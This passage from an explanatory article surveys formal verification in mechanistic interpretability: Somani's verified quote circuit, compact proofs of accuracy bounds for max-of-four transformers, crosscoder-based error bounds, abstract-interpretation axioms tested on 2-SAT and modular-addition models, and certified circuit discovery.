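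Somani then built a circuit instead, by replacing the learned attention patterns of two heads in a quote circuit with small programs that choose where to attend by fixed rules about tokens and positions. This removes the products of queries and keys that make attention hard to analyse. The altered model needed further training to get all the prompts right, but when he trained the whole model, it learned to answer correctly without the programs.

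Much of this bypass existed before Somani inserted any programs. When he switched off both heads in the original model, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. He therefore froze every parameter except those that carry information into and out of the program heads. These parameters have no effect when the heads are switched off, so training them cannot create a new route around the programs.

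The final circuit has three edges: from the token embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to one program head, and from the head to the output scores. It has all four properties on the 1,280 prompts, and the checks took 67 seconds in exact rational arithmetic. Deleting any of the edges changes the circuit's choice on 640 of the 1,280 prompts.

The verification covers only this modified and calibrated model. Somani doesn't claim that the original model contains a three-edge circuit, or that its own heads follow the rules he installed. The older route survives even in the modified model, which still gets 1,256 prompts right with the program heads switched off. The edges are therefore necessary within the circuit but not in the full model.

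Most of the proof is also a form of exhaustive testing, because equivalence, invariance and edge necessity involve only the listed prompts. Robustness covers infinitely many vectors, but at the very last step, where only a weighted sum remains. If the correct mark leads by a margin m, and the two marks have output weights u and u′, the choice is safe as long as

$$\epsilon < \frac{m}{\sum_i |u_i - u'_i|}.$$

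The smallest such radius over the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515. The formula is exact, but it doesn't show which changes to a prompt would move the final vector by that much. Somani built the circuit on the same prompts, so the results give no evidence about other prompts. He reports a short prompt outside the list on which the solver found a wrong answer.

### Understanding as a shorter proof

A proof can cover a whole model without going prompt by prompt. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all its inputs, and used an explanation of the model to shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP or normalisation, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

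The shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0. The longest consists of running the model on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact accuracy. Each proof between these extremes has two parts. The first is an argument that a certain computation on the weights never overestimates accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of that computation for a particular model, and it makes up nearly all of the proof's length.

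The explanation of these models is that the head attends much more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. A number's position hardly matters, nor does the path that bypasses the head.

The first saving is possible because the head outputs a weighted average. Take the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12. Gross and colleagues prove that the model answers correctly on it if the model also does so on a smaller set of sequences made from the same numbers. These are the sequences that contain 40, end in 12 and include at most one other number, such as 5, 5, 40, 12. This leaves at most about a million cases to check instead of 16.8 million, and each case takes very little compute if the weight matrices are multiplied together in advance.

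Grouping these cases reduces the computation further. Because the attention a number receives depends mainly on its size, the proof can treat all sufficiently small third numbers together and use the worst case among them. Other proofs replace the matrix of attention scores with its largest component, which is about 620 times as large as the second largest.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
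|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Simpler sequences only | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Also simplified bypass path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |

The last column gives the number of free values that the proof has to take from the model, which measures how much the explanation leaves out. Running the model on all sequences takes 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. The first saving makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than 5 percentage points. The next makes the proof another 16 times shorter and lowers the bound by a further 25 points. In these small models, simplifying the attention scores lowered the bound further without shortening the proof.

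Part of the loss is the same as in x − x. Suppose a proof bounds 10y + (z − 10y) from below by minimizing each term separately, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The minimums are 0 and −10, which add up to −10, but the sum is just z, which is never below 0. Gross and colleagues average the second term over z, which gives 0.5 − 10y, and move this average into the first term. The terms are then 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their minimums add up to 0. Without this trick, the bound in the third row of the table would be 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

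The bounds also depended on how well the explanation fitted the model. Among proofs of the same kind, which were about the same length, models whose attention scores were closer to a single component tended to get higher bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures both an explanation's accuracy, through the bound, and its simplicity, through the length of the proof.

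The main obstacle is the build-up of small, unexplained errors. The matrix of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices. Replacing the whole product with its largest component causes a small error. Replacing each factor separately would take less computation, but the proof must then assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error estimate is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the accuracy bound trivial. The errors mostly cancel in the actual model, but the only way to prove this was to multiply out the matrices, which the proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases, which would no longer be sound.

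### Later compact proofs

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the method to MLPs, which the first models lacked. Running an MLP of width w and input dimension d on n inputs takes about n·w·d operations, and the paper aims for a bound that can be computed in about w·d + n. For 10,000 inputs, with w = 500 and d = 100, this would reduce 500 million operations to 60,000. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a 2025 study of networks that learn group operations (a generalisation of modular addition) found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof.

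In all this work, people had to write a new proof for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but rebuilds the activations of many layers from a single set of features. If layer l has the Lipschitz constant K_l, and the features predict its output with an additional error of at most e_l, the total error satisfies

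$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l.$$

With K = 2 and e = 0.1 in every layer, the bound after 12 layers is about 410. For the 33-million-parameter language model in the experiments, the bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

Part of e_l comes from features that act on the same neuron, because a ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. To reduce this error, the researchers added a penalty to the crosscoder's training that encourages one feature to dominate each neuron on each input. The dominant feature's average share of the total rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. When they deleted all but the dominant feature at every neuron in the second layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63% of its performance, while an ordinary one kept 10%. The penalty reduces one source of error in the bound for the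 whole model, but the bound is still not useful.

### Axioms for an explanation

An explanation can also be a program meant to mirror the network step by step. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* borrows the functions α and γ from abstract interpretation to define when such a program is accurate. The analyst divides the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. After step i, αᵢ translates the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into activations. The program must satisfy four axioms at every step, each for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs.

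| Axiom | Condition at step i |
|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | Running the network's first i steps and translating the result gives the same symbols as running the explanation's first i steps. |
| 2. Component equivalence | The same holds for step i alone, when the explanation starts from the network's translated activations after step i − 1. |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Replacing the network's first i steps with the explanation's, and translating back, leaves the final output unchanged. |
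| 4. Component replaceability | Replacing only step i leaves the final output unchanged. |

For a single set of activations y, the second axiom is αᵢ(f(y)) = f#(αᵢ₋₁(y)), where f is the network's step and f# is the explanation's. The axiom has the same form as the completeness condition for abstract domains, but it only has to hold for most inputs. The function γ also differs, because here it returns one representative of a description instead of everything the description covers.

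The second axiom doesn't imply the first. If each step fails on up to 5% of inputs, and different steps fail on different inputs, then for every input, at least one step of a 20-step explanation may fail.

The paper tests the axioms on a small transformer trained to decide whether a 2-SAT formula has a solution. Each formula has ten clauses of two literals, such as "x₁ or not x₂", and up to five variables. According to the explanation, the first block turns the text into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons each respond to formulas that certain truth assignments satisfy, and the output layer returns "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. The researchers described the neurons with decision trees and, separately, with simple lists of assignments. The table gives upper limits on ε at 95% confidence.

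| Step | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Neurons, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Neurons, lists | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Output, after decision trees | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Output, after lists | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The lists describe the neurons less accurately than the decision trees do, but substituting them changes the model's answer less often, so a test of the output alone would have favoured the lists. The low values for the neurons under axioms 3 and 4 also depend partly on γ, which sets every active neuron to 2, although α counts a neuron as active from 0.5. Without this amplification, the values rise to 0.249 for the decision trees and 0.135 for the lists.

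The second test uses a well-known explanation of a model that adds two numbers modulo 113. According to this explanation, the model converts the numbers to sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines them with trigonometric identities, and picks the answer that fits best. The explanation matched on every test input, which gives an upper limit of 0.000335 for ε. But the model's intermediate values are continuous, so the analyst must decide when two of them count as equal. At the second step, the paper counts values as equal if they have the same effect on everything downstream. Comparing the values rounded to one decimal place instead gave an ε of 1. The low limit on ε therefore supports the explanation of the model's outputs much more than the account of its intermediate values.

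Neither test gives a sound guarantee. The smallest value in the 2-SAT table, 0.0000374, is the statistical upper limit on the error rate after no mismatches in 80,000 instances. There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to write a ten-clause instance, and if all were equally likely, that error rate would still allow hundreds of trillions of exceptions. The limit also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set. Modular addition has only 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers, so testing them all would give a definite answer instead of an estimate.

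Such exceptions do occur. In another of Somani's experiments, a program agreed with a quote circuit on all the examples used to choose it. A solver then found a three-token input on which the two disagreed. Given `!`, `"`, `!`, the circuit answered with a single quote and the program with a double quote.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use statistics for a different guarantee, which concerns the examples that researchers use to find a circuit. Swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change the circuit considerably. Their method deletes each example with probability p, runs any existing discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a component if the algorithm selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, excludes it if the algorithm leaves it out equally often, and otherwise makes no decision. With high confidence, the included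 and excluded components then stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4. Even if the runs agreed perfectly, r could not exceed 6 at this p. Each run has to discard most of the examples, because at p = 0.5 the guarantee covers no edits. The resulting circuits were up to 80% smaller than ordinary ones and up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. The guarantee covers only the stability of the selection, not this measured accuracy, so an algorithm that ignored its examples and always returned the same 20 neurons would get a certificate for every component.
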